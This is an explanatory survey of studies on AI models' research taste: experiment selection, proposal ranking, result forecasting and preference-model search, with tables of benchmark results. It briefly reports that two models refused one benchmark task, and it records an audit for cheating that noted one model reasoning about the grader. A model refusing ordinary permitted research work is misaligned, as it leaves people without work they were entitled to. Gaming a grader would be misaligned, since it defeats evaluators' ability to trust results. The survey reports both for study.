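The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change in rate.

Both trends can hold because experiments bring diminishing returns. Suppose an expert's score on the scale from 0 to 1 is 0.90 after 10 hours, 0.95 after 20 and 1.00 after 40, so each doubling of compute adds 0.05. A model that is always 0.05 ahead reaches 1.00 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.05. A second model that is always 0.10 ahead reaches 1.00 after 10 hours and finishes at 1.10. Their compute multipliers are 2x and 4x, but their final scores differ by less than 5%.

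Near the expert's level, a small improvement in a model's result saves a lot of compute, while lower down, where an expert's score climbs quickly, even a large improvement can save little. The published figures fit this pattern. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about tenfold and the performance multiplier about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose another eightfold, but the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold.

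Some of the acceleration may therefore come from models' current position on the curve rather than from faster improvement in their judgement. The compute savings are real either way. A lab short of GPUs should care about the first trend, while one that wants the best possible final result should care more about the second.

The evidence that final scores have not accelerated is also fairly weak. Jaffe and Sherburn tested that trend for a change too. The most likely date was again the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, but the change was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.12).

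They are more confident in the recent doubling time than in any one model's multiplier, and their checks support this. The median estimate stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months when they changed the references, the way of fitting the trend or the set of models, and when they compared every model directly with the experts. Shorter budgets gave slower doubling, though the estimate stayed within the original interval with budgets of 10 hours or more. But the recent trend covers less than a year of releases, all measured on the same eight tasks.

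### How original the winning ideas were

Results can improve without new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature for precedents and then classify 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. A "tuned" submission adjusts the settings of an existing recipe. A "composed" one combines published components into a whole that nobody had published. A "modified" one changes the structure of at least one component, and an "invented" one has at least one structural component with no precedent in the literature.

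In the nine-language task, for instance, adjusting the threshold of a standard quality filter would be tuning, while combining that filter with a published rule for dividing the budget between languages would be composing.

None of the 540 submissions counted as invented. Fable 5.0 also checked about 1,600 experiments from the top tenth of runs, including failed ones, and found no inventions. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5x were tuned, and most from stronger runs were composed. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, modified submissions made up no more than one in 30 of any model's submissions.

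The experts' official submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so the experts didn't invent anything either. The 8% is about two submissions out of only 24 expert runs, so the labels are poor evidence that people are more original than models. They show that nobody needed an invention to do well on these tasks within 40 GPU hours. TasteVal therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could find a new kind of architecture.

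### More thinking between experiments

Opus 5.0 scored 0.58x at its low reasoning setting, 0.97x at medium and 1.29x at maximum. The same model can look clearly worse than the experts or slightly better, depending on how much it reasons. The compute multiplier does not count this reasoning, because it uses no GPU hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn also built a scaffold that made Opus 5.0 keep working while an experiment ran, until the model had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On the six tasks used for this comparison, Opus 5.0 with the scaffold was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as Opus 5.0 at its ordinary maximum, and it cost 53% more. The interval for that ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so the scaffold may not have improved efficiency.

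The model's behaviour changed more noticeably. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result, listed conditions for stopping a run, and searched the literature more widely. It also cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, up from 1.25. Such predictions could help an agent avoid runs whose results it can already foresee. In a separate study, Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models predict scores.

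### One agent doing both jobs

Splitting the work could put a model at a disadvantage, because it never sees the code or raw logs and might miss clues in them. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 both choose the experiments and write the code on all eight tasks. It scored 0.80x alone and 0.84x with a separate coding agent, a difference well within the noise.

When working alone, the agent did about three times as many training runs as the divided setup but scored its work about half as often. It was also slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score. It cost $101 per run in model fees, compared with $190 for the divided setup.

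The check covers only one model, and the uncertainty is large enough that either setup could be substantially better. The two setups also used different reasoning settings for the coding. Still, the check shows no sign that the split hides much ability. A team that wants the work done cheaply would probably use one agent, while the split helps identify which parts of the work a model does well.

### Withholding the scoring rule

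Each TasteVal task comes with a validation score that closely resembles the final test, but researchers often have to work out for themselves how to measure progress. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made "messy" versions of four tasks. The model was told that a hidden score existed, but not how it worked, and it had no validation set or validation scores.

On these four tasks, the multiplier roughly halved for both Opus 5.0 (from 1.12x to 0.54x) and the older Opus 4.5 (from 0.14x to 0.057x). With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant.

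Both models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often chose public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its tests often predicted the score on the hidden test poorly. For example, if the hidden test uses clean articles and the training data is raw web text, testing on held-out training text will favor the wrong changes. A researcher in this position has to decide what would count as evidence before choosing any experiment, whereas the ordinary TasteVal tasks specify this in advance.

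No experts tried the messy versions, so the 0.54x compares Opus 5.0 without the scoring rule to experts who had it. It does not show that Opus 5.0 is worse than experts under equal conditions, because the experts' scores might have dropped just as much without the rule. The two models' scores fell by similar proportions, which gives no reason to think that newer models cope better with a missing score, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

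### How firm the human comparison is

The wide intervals come mostly from differences between tasks. Multipliers on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. The overall figure is their geometric mean, so 10x on one task and 0.1x on another average out to 1x. Performance on some kinds of problem could therefore be much worse than the overall 2.3x. With eight tasks, replacing one or two could change the result considerably.

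Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused the same one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data and rescored everyone, including the experts, on the other seven. Opus 5.5 then scored 2.25x and Fable 5.1 scored 1.68x, so leaving out the task hardly affected the comparison. The refusals do matter in practice, because a lab that needed that task done would have got nothing from either model.

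The intervals account for variation in tasks and model runs, but not for uncertainty in the human baseline, because they keep the experts' attempts fixed. With 24 experts and eight tasks, each task had three attempts on average, and the experts' results varied a lot. A stronger expert on a few tasks would have lowered every model's multiplier, including the 1.15 lower bound of Opus 5.5's interval. It is more accurate to describe the result as "better than the best of about three qualified people" than as "better than human experts".

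The experts may also have been at a disadvantage. The monitor rejected 5.6 of their requests per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, usually because a description was too vague. Rejections used no GPU time and became much rarer as the experts gained practice, so the effect was probably modest. The experts also could not use AI help, which is a bigger departure from normal work. TasteVal compares a model with an unaided person and does not measure how either would compare with a person using a model.

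A longer GPU budget might have helped the experts, but Jaffe and Sherburn saw no clear sign that it would have put the experts ahead. Their figures vary little across shorter budgets, and Opus 5.5 stays between 2.0x and 2.4x at every cutoff of 10 hours or more.

Cheating does not seem to explain the models' results. An auditing agent based on Opus 5.5 examined every submission, and Jaffe and Sherburn checked the flagged ones by hand. The agent flagged none of the official submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its maximum setting. In a review of 16 Fable 5.1 runs, Jaffe and Sherburn found that the model discussed a possible grader in about half, and in those runs it often took the stricter reading of a rule to avoid disqualification.

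The tasks are a more serious limit on what the result means. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise, and every experiment can run on one GPU. Researchers at the leading labs run many experiments at once on much larger systems, where a mistake wastes more resources and results take longer. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks 7.5 on a 16-factor messiness scale from the evaluation group METR, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier METR benchmark. But they gave the ratings themselves, and they say the factors missing from their tasks are among the most important in frontier research.

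The scoring also gives no credit for an ablation that explains why a change worked unless the explanation leads to a better submission. An agent could do well by hill-climbing on the validation score without ever finding out why a change helped. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that recent models choose efficient experiments for improving a known score, but much weaker evidence about whether they choose experiments that settle a question.

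### Newer models and messier work

The newest models in the study already have successors. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested two of these successors and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its index of general capability. Work tasks usually combine choosing what to do, doing it and writing it up, so Hong's results don't contradict TasteVal. But they make it risky to treat the 2.3x figure as a general measure of research ability.

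*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower estimate of AI research taste than TasteVal's headline might suggest. In the median case of its forecasting model, AI in September 2026 has the research taste of a median researcher. Lifland and colleagues inferred this from how fast AI research appears to be speeding up, not from testing models on research problems. Their concept of taste is also broader than TasteVal's, which excludes the choice of problem.

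Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite TasteVal's result but call AI research a "much cleaner field" than their own, political economy. They asked 19 models, up to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of American politics. PhD candidates and language models then made blind comparisons between the proposals and condensed versions of papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. GPT-4's designs won 9% of the time, but almost every leading model released since January 2026 beat Snyder's published designs. The graders still found many of the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

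This fits the idea that models have become good at designing a study before becoming good at choosing what to study. The evidence that they are not yet good at choosing is weak, though, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. The graders also saw only proposals, not results that would show whether a design worked.

In machine learning, *IdeaTaste* had agents read the literature up to 2025 and propose research, then compared their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The agents matched those communities in broad directions but fell far behind in the concrete approaches they proposed. TasteVal's models also had to propose concrete approaches, but they could try about two dozen and see a score after each.

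## Proposing experiments and ranking them

Jaffe and Sherburn gave every model a problem to solve and a score to improve. Kanke's rTaste study, from October 2026, instead put six models in the position of a researcher who has just read an interesting paper and must decide what is worth testing. The models proposed follow-up experiments, forecast the results, and ranked the experiments by how worth pursuing they were. Kanke then compared the forecasts and rankings with real results.

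### From a paper to five experiments

The study used seven papers on language processing, all with public code and first posted between 3 August and 24 September 2026. Papers this new have few published follow-ups for an agent to find and copy. The agent received the full text, images of the pages and access to the code, but no summary or hint about what to study. It could search the literature, and then had to propose five pilot experiments that fitted the 45-minute GPU limit. According to the prompt, a pilot is useful only if its outcome is not obvious in advance.

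The agent wrote a plan for each pilot before any of them ran. Each plan stated a hypothesis, the closest earlier work, the method, and a single number the experiment would produce, with a passing threshold. Once the five plans were final, the agent gave each one a probability of passing and ranked them.

Each model worked on each paper twice, once alone and once as a team of four copies. In a team, two copies drafted experiments independently, a third criticized the drafts, and a fourth chose and revised the final five. This would have produced 84 batches of five experiments, but the provider of Claude Opus 5.5 refused the requests for one batch, which left 83 batches and 415 experiments. Either Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the code for each experiment without seeing its rank or forecast. All but three experiments produced a result.

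Three language models (Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7) then audited the results. An experiment counted as sound if most auditors found that it followed its plan and that its evidence was valid. It counted as valuable if their median rating was at least 2 on a 0–3 scale, and as new if neither of two model judges with a search tool found closely matching earlier work.

### What the agents proposed

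Of the 415 experiments, 369 were sound, but only 194 were also valuable and new. Most of the others repeated earlier work or had little research value, which better coding would not have fixed.

Kanke also counted how many of the 194 good experiments were non-obvious and went beyond the paper. Three model reviewers estimated how many of ten researchers in the area would put each idea among their first ten follow-ups to the paper. An experiment qualified if at least two reviewers estimated two researchers or fewer, and agreed that it built on the paper or opened a new direction instead of checking the paper's claims. Experiments that the paper had already reported or named as future work were excluded. Of the 194, 73 qualified.

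| Model | Sound, valuable and new, out of 5 (alone / team) | Beyond the paper and non-obvious | Cost per batch (alone / team) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 / 3.71 | 42 of 70 | $10 / $13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.33 / 3.14 | 10 of 65 | $24 / $37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.57 / 3.29 | 42 of 70 | $17 / $30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.43 / 2.86 | 7 of 70 | $26 / $46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.71 / 2.00 | 13 of 70 | $9 / $8 |
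| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.14 / 1.00 | 12 of 70 | $7 / $9 |

About three in five of the experiments proposed by the four larger models were good, and the models differed mainly in the kind of experiment they proposed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the non-obvious ones. About half of Opus 5.5's experiments checked a claim in the paper, compared with 8 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 70. The non-obvious experiments were good at least as often as the rest, but they were not necessarily more promising, since reviewers recommended a larger study more often for experiments from Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

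Working as a team added 0.71 good experiments per batch on average, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 1.52. The two smaller models seemed to benefit most, and a team of GPT-6 Luna agents cost no more than one working alone.

Across all six models, 66% of the experiments built on the paper, for example by putting its method to a use not tried in the paper. Another 24% checked one of the paper's claims, and 5% pursued a direction that the paper only suggested. The agents often searched their way to ideas they could have had without searching. When Kanke gave each of the six models only the paper and asked for ten follow-ups, 44% of the agents' experiments matched something on these lists. One paper described a faster way of generating text and argued in an appendix that the method was correct. All eight batches from the four larger models began with the same check of that argument.

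A lab that ran all eight batches would have paid for that check eight times. Running it once could still be worth the money, because having a single agent propose and run an experiment cost about $3 on average. Only models wrote lists, and human researchers might have converged on the same check.

### Learning from a missed threshold

Whether an experiment passes depends partly on how strict a threshold its agent set. In the example from the opening section, four experiments found the same effect, but one failed because its agent had set a higher threshold. It also depends on how the agent compares the result with the threshold. Suppose an experiment measures a gain of 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 9, and the threshold is 5. The experiment passes if the plan uses the measured gain but fails if it uses the bottom of the interval.

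GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol compared a bound of the interval with the threshold in 122 of their 140 experiments, while the other four models did so in 15 of 275. Partly for this reason, 25% of the sound experiments from Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed, compared with 52% of those from Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Ranking the models by pass rate would therefore penalize the two that set stricter tests.

An experiment that misses its threshold can still be informative. If a precise measurement shows that a change expected to help makes no difference, the researcher can drop the idea. The reviewers judged that half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. They found the evidence inconclusive for 20% of those that passed. Since 234 sound experiments missed and 135 passed, about as many informative results came from misses as from passes.

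### How good the forecasts were

Kanke measured the agents' forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of experiments, pᵢ is the forecast probability that experiment i will pass, and oᵢ is 1 if it passes and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast adds 0.04 to the sum if the experiment passes and 0.64 if it fails, so confident mistakes raise the score the most. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25 regardless of the results.

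The agents scored 0.192. Kanke compared this with a simple baseline that predicted, for every experiment on one paper, the pass rate from the other six papers. The baseline scored 0.240, which is worse, so the agents had some ability to predict how their experiments would turn out.

However, the agents did not clearly forecast better than a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five plans. The agent's score was better by 0.006, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Averaging the forecasts of fresh copies of all six models gave a score of 0.179, which was better than the agents' own.

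The design may explain part of this. Each plan had to be complete enough for another agent to code, so the fresh copy could read most of what mattered. The agents also couldn't run anything before forecasting. A human researcher would often have half-working code or an early result by then, which might give them a real advantage over someone who had only read the plan.

Individual models' scores are hard to compare because some models set thresholds that their experiments rarely passed, which makes their results easier to forecast. The last column below shows roughly what each agent would have scored if it had forecast its own overall pass rate every time.

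| Model | Experiments that passed | Agent's Brier score | Score from always forecasting that pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.21 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.21 |

Astra's score is much better than Fable 5.1's, but a good part of the gap comes from Astra's lower pass rate. Luna would have scored better by predicting 29% for every experiment. On average, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 underestimated their experiments' chances of passing, while the other four models overestimated theirs.

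### How good the rankings were

After the experiments had run, the three auditors ranked each batch by research value. The agent's top choice was the auditors' favorite in 38% of batches, compared with 20% expected for a random pick. But it was the favorite only 3 percentage points more often than the experiment the agent had written down first (95% interval −8 to 15). Top choices were also no more likely than random picks to be sound, valuable and new.

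In 47% of batches, the agent's top-ranked experiment was the one it had written first. Agents may start with their best idea, so writing order may reflect some judgment, but the separate ranking step added no clear improvement. The agents also tended to write obvious ideas first. The first experiment matched one of the lists of obvious follow-ups in 61% of batches, and the fifth did in 35%.

Agreement with the auditors is an imperfect test of the rankings. The agents ranked experiments by how worthwhile they were to pursue, while the auditors ranked them by the evidence they had produced. A risky experiment can be a sensible first choice and still produce no useful evidence. The auditors also shared some of the agents' preferences, such as favoring obvious follow-ups, and two of the three auditors were models that Kanke was testing. Some of the agreement may therefore come from these shared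 preferences, so the 38% could overstate how well the agents chose.

However, the agents had little reason to rank carefully, because they knew all five experiments would run. An agent might rank more carefully if its ranking decided which experiments ran.

Models assigned every label in the study. Kanke checked the auditors once by having another model plant a defect in copies of ten finished experiments. The auditors caught eight of the ten and raised no false alarms on the originals. They agreed moderately well with each other about research value, but poorly about whether an experiment had followed its plan. The two judges of novelty also differed a lot. Opus 5.5 found close earlier work for 28 experiments, and GPT-6.1 Sol found it for 117. The count of 194 good experiments would change with a different pair of judges. The study also has no human baseline, so nobody knows how many good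 experiments a group of researchers would have produced from the same papers.

### Ideas before and after people tried them

Two linked studies at Stanford University compared a much older model with people. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 language-processing researchers to each propose a new way of prompting language models. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of the same topics, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Ideas from both sources were put into a common style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which source each came from.

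The reviewers rated the agent's top ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 and 4.68. One of the researchers also picked 49 of the agent's ideas by hand. These averaged 5.34 overall, and only 17 of them were among the 49 that the agent had ranked highest. One person's choices are weak evidence, but they suggest that the agent had better ideas than the ones it ranked highest.

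A separate test of the ranking method weakly supports the same conclusion. When Si and colleagues tested the method on the best- and worst-rated quarters of all the ideas, it agreed with the reviewers 53% of the time. The reviewers agreed with each other only 56% of the time on a similar test, so a method that judged exactly as one expert did would not have scored much higher. The human ideas were also a modest baseline, because most of the writers thought of theirs on the spot and, on average, placed them in the top 43% of their past ideas.

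In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, researchers carried out 19 of the human writers' ideas and 24 of the agent's from this study, spending an average of 103 hours turning each into a short paper. After execution, the average overall score fell from 4.60 to 3.97 for the human ideas and from 5.38 to 3.41 for the agent's. The average effectiveness score stayed at about 4.8 for the human ideas but fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for the agent's. The human ideas finished with higher scores on every measure, but none of these final differences was statistically significant when the analysis used one average score per project. The larger drop in the agent's scores was significant in that analysis.

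Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that a method would work, and some said so. Reviewers of the finished papers could see that it had not, and they noticed missing baselines and heavy computing requirements that the earlier reviewers had mostly overlooked. The agent also proposed some studies that were too expensive to run. The researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one in six of the agent's projects, but in none of the projects based on human ideas. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

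Scores before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases. Among the agent's ideas, proposals rated more exciting even tended to lead to papers rated less exciting. This is a problem for any ranking of untested proposals, whether a person or a model makes it. But all the ideas concerned prompting methods, and the study can't show whether scores for ideas from the models of late 2026 would fall as much.

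### Predicting which proposals experts prefer

TASTE, the benchmark from Baig and colleagues, tests only the ranking step. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the AI safety proposals in it, and the tested models had to predict which of two an experienced researcher had scored higher. Fable 5 reached 60% and human researchers 77%, but the size of this gap depends on how the human figure is estimated. The 77% includes pairs in which different people scored the two proposals. When Baig and colleagues counted only pairs in which one other researcher had scored both, agreement rose to 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs met that condition.

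Transcripts of the researchers' discussions suggest why proposals are hard to rank. Of 129 disagreements, 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and 17% came from misreading the proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading and an experiment can settle a question of fact, but neither will necessarily settle a disagreement about how much novelty should count.

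Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Many models also gave too much weight to the question a proposal was meant to answer, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs written for different questions, but on only 31% of pairs written for the same question. Hiding the question raised its accuracy on same-question pairs to 47%. There were only 18 of these pairs, so these figures are rough.

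Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their own ratings of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). The models' ratings of novelty predicted the researchers' preferences better (0.36 to 0.51), yet barely correlated with the models' own preferences. The models could evidently recognize something the experts valued, but gave it little weight. Kanke's results show a similar pattern, with fresh copies of the models ranking a non-obvious experiment first less often than random picking would have.

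More reasoning helped Fable 5, whose accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. No other model improved consistently.

A model that judges proposals one at a time may also approve too many of them. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones and, according to Kanke's summary, found a strong bias toward approval. An agent that approves nearly everything cannot use its own verdicts to shorten a list, so it has to compare the proposals with each other.

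In December 2025, Baig and colleagues had a model write 40 proposals, picked the best two themselves, and entered them in the selection round for a research fellowship. The selectors didn't know that a model was involved. One proposal came 37th out of 74, and the other came last even though people had picked it from the 40. With only two entries, the trial mainly shows that selectors could rank a model's proposal about level with a middling human one.

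### How varied the proposals are

A good ranking is of limited use if many of the ideas are near-duplicates. Si and colleagues had a model generate 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. Later batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas, so generating more would have added little.

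Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, looked for the same narrowing across 12 fields of science. They gave agents five related papers at a time and collected 219,655 ideas from five scaffolds and five models. Four of the models were fairly small open models, and the fifth was GPT-5.4. They used a text-embedding program to convert each idea into a list of numbers, with similar ideas getting similar numbers, and then measured the distances between the lists.

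Two AI ideas in the same research area were 0.554 apart on average, compared with 0.599 for two human papers. Combining different models or scaffolds added only a little variety, since ideas from two different models were just 0.570 apart. GPT-5.4's ideas were closer together than any other model's, so the narrowness isn't limited to small models.

The AI ideas also stayed closer to their five starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the agents had to base an idea on all five papers, whereas a human author may cite one of them only in passing. Agents that could search for more papers moved further from the starting point than those that could not, which suggests that the five papers themselves limited the ideas.

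Tang and Yang then had a language model separate each idea into a research question and its methods. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question absent from the five papers, while 90.4% used a new method. This fits Kanke's finding that few agents departed from the direction of the paper they had read, and the lack of inventions among the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified.

The study gives weaker evidence about whether the narrower ideas are worse. Tang and Yang estimated each idea's likely impact from the citations of the 20 human papers most similar to it, and the AI ideas scored 21% lower than the later human papers. But when they tested this method on human papers, the estimates correlated at only 0.155 with the papers' actual citations. GPT-5.4's ideas, which were the most tightly clustered, scored about as high as the human papers.

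## Predicting results and spending a limited budget

Agents can propose experiments much faster than anyone can run them, so only some can get GPU time. Forecasts can help choose them in two ways. An agent can skip runs whose results it can already predict, which leaves the budget for runs with uncertain results. It can also pick the candidates it expects to score best, even when it is confident of their results. Researchers have mostly tested this second use.

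### Predicting a score

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models forecast the results of experiments from TasteVal. They sampled 1,173 experiments, proposed by models and by human experts, from 120 runs on four of their tasks. For each experiment, a model read the task, the experiment's description, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same run. It then predicted the experiment's validation score.

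Scores on different tasks have different units, so Jaffe and Sherburn scaled each error by how much the scores in that run usually moved:

scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average |change between consecutive earlier scores|

Suppose the earlier experiments in a run had losses of 3.40, 3.34 and 3.36. The changes are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04. If the model predicts 3.33 and the experiment gives 3.35, the scaled error is 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.5. Jaffe and Sherburn capped each error at 2 so that a few wild guesses would not dominate the average, then averaged the errors within each task and across tasks.

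Always predicting the run's last score gives an error of 0.608, and always predicting its best score so far gives 0.561. No forecaster can reach zero, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds and estimated that the lowest achievable error is 0.211. The true minimum is probably higher, because their estimate leaves out the variation from a coding agent implementing the same description in different ways.

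Models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which puts their error near 0.41, or about two fifths of the usual step between experiments. That is probably accurate enough to spot a run that will go badly wrong, but not to choose between two small variations of one recipe.

Progress has also been slow. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models won't close 90% of the gap until October 2030. But the compute multiplier has been doubling every three months, so better score forecasting can explain only part of that rise, unless models forecast much better during their own projects than when asked once about someone else's.

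### Predicting which idea will win

A researcher choosing between two ideas only needs to know which is better. The system in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* was trained to predict this using 6,000 pairs of published ideas with known results. It was right on 64.4% of the language-processing pairs, the part of the test on which it beat human experts. o3, which had the same paper-search tool but not this training, did no better than chance, so most of the system's advantage probably came from training on past results. However, both ideas in each pair came from conference papers, so the test doesn't show how well the system would filter out the many ideas that never make it into one.

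*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) took its pairs from public leaderboards and trained much smaller models of 8 billion parameters. Each question names the benchmark, so a method can win in one question and lose in another.

*ArchitectureIQ* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions that don't draw on the research literature. Each question describes a dataset and several candidates, each a combination of model, optimizer, loss function and training budget, with its code. The tested model has to pick the candidate with the best test result without seeing any training results. The correct answer is based on ten seeds, so a single lucky run is less likely to decide it.

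### What past results add

Most research groups have records of their own earlier experiments, which these tests leave out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how much such records help. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, including pre-training small language models, training a model to write code, and making text generation faster. The experiments had used 171,862 H100 hours. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each proposed change would improve on a fixed reference recipe, with or without records of other experiments in its prompt.

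The predictions were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated. Records from the same setting raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77 across five settings. In five pre-training settings, records from other settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73, although the model had seen no results from the setting it was predicting.

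In one of the settings, Wang and colleagues also compared records with other ways of improving the forecasts:

| Forecaster | Rank correlation without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest to strongest of 13 models | −0.36 to 0.62 | 0.64 to 0.90 |
| Opus 5, lowest reasoning setting | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Without records, Opus 5's highest reasoning setting reached only 0.65. The weakest model with records beat the strongest model without them, so extra reasoning did not make up for the missing records. This may be one reason why the agents in rTaste forecast their own pilots no better than fresh copies did. Those agents worked from new papers and had no earlier runs to learn from.

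Past results can also be misleading. One reference recipe, Nanochat, already used an optimizer called Muon. A simple statistical method that averages the outcomes of the most similar past experiments predicted that a variant of Muon would improve the loss by 0.018 bits per byte, because similar changes had helped other recipes. The variant worsened the loss by 0.036. Opus 5 had predicted a worsening of 0.035 without any records of past experiments.

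Wang and colleagues then had the forecasters pick 3 candidates out of 16, and measured how far the best pick fell short of the best candidate. In one pre-training setting, random picks fell short by 0.0132 bits per byte, Opus 5 without records by 0.0028, and Opus 5 with records by 0.0007. General knowledge therefore accounted for most of the improvement over random picks, and records removed most of the remaining shortfall. For speeding up text generation, however, the simple statistical method fell short by less than Opus 5 did with the same records.

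Over eight rounds with 24 picks in total, starting with records from the same setting raised the best gain found by 15.8% compared with starting without records. Records from other settings raised it by 11.6%. These figures exclude the resources used to produce the records, so the method suits a lab that already has an archive of its experiments, including failed ones.

### Choosing one candidate out of fifteen

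Research agents that use such forecasts work in a loop. The agent writes more candidates than its budget allows it to run, and a model scores or compares them. The agent then runs the most promising ones and uses the results to guide the next batch. Tree search arranges candidates as branches from earlier solutions, while evolutionary search keeps a pool of solutions and makes altered copies of the better ones.

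Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, added a selection step to AIRA-dojo, an agent that uses both ideas. In early trials they found language models unreliable at forecasting scores, so they asked the models for comparisons instead. The results from Wang and colleagues support that decision. In the setting where Opus 5's rank correlation reached 0.90, records reduced its average error in predicting the size of the gain only from 0.029 to 0.020 bits per byte.

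The version that relies on reasoning alone works like this:

1. The agent takes the solution with the highest validation score so far.
2. It writes 15 altered versions of it, with a plan and code for each, and runs none of them.
3. The preference model reads earlier working solutions from nearby in the tree, along with their scores.
4. It compares the 15 candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament, which takes 14 comparisons.
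5. The agent runs the winner in full and adds it to the tree with its score.

The second version runs pilot experiments before the tournament. An agent with a copy of the same computing environment has five minutes to test cut-down versions of the candidates and write up its findings, and the preference model reads these notes when it compares the candidates. Foster and colleagues used pilots only for drafting and improving solutions. When fixing a bug, the agent picked a candidate at random.

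They tested both versions on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine learning tasks. The agent had 24 hours on one H200 GPU per task, and they repeated each task ten times. A score of 0 corresponds to the worst result any agent had produced and 1 to the best published result. The same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the candidates and chose between them, so a stronger judge can't explain the gains.

| How the agent chose a candidate | Average score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
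|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| Reasoning alone | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Reasoning and pilots | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Running all 15 and keeping the best on validation | 0.748 | n/a |

The last row is an upper bound because Foster and colleagues counted only the winner's running time. Reasoning alone achieved about 40% of the possible improvement, and pilots achieved about 70%. Running pilots slowed the agent at first because they used GPU time, but it later overtook the version without pilots.

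Even the ceiling is only 0.064 above random choice. The quality of the 15 candidates, or the choice of which solution to build on, may well have limited the agent more than its choice among those candidates. The advantage was also unreliable on any single run. A run with either kind of selection had about a 59% chance of beating a run without selection on a randomly chosen task, and the 95% intervals only just exclude 50%.

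The 24 hours do not include time spent running the language model. For the version without pilots, this came to 40 minutes per run, and counting it would lower the score only from 0.711 to 0.708. Larger models or slower servers would take longer.

### Choosing between kinds of experiment

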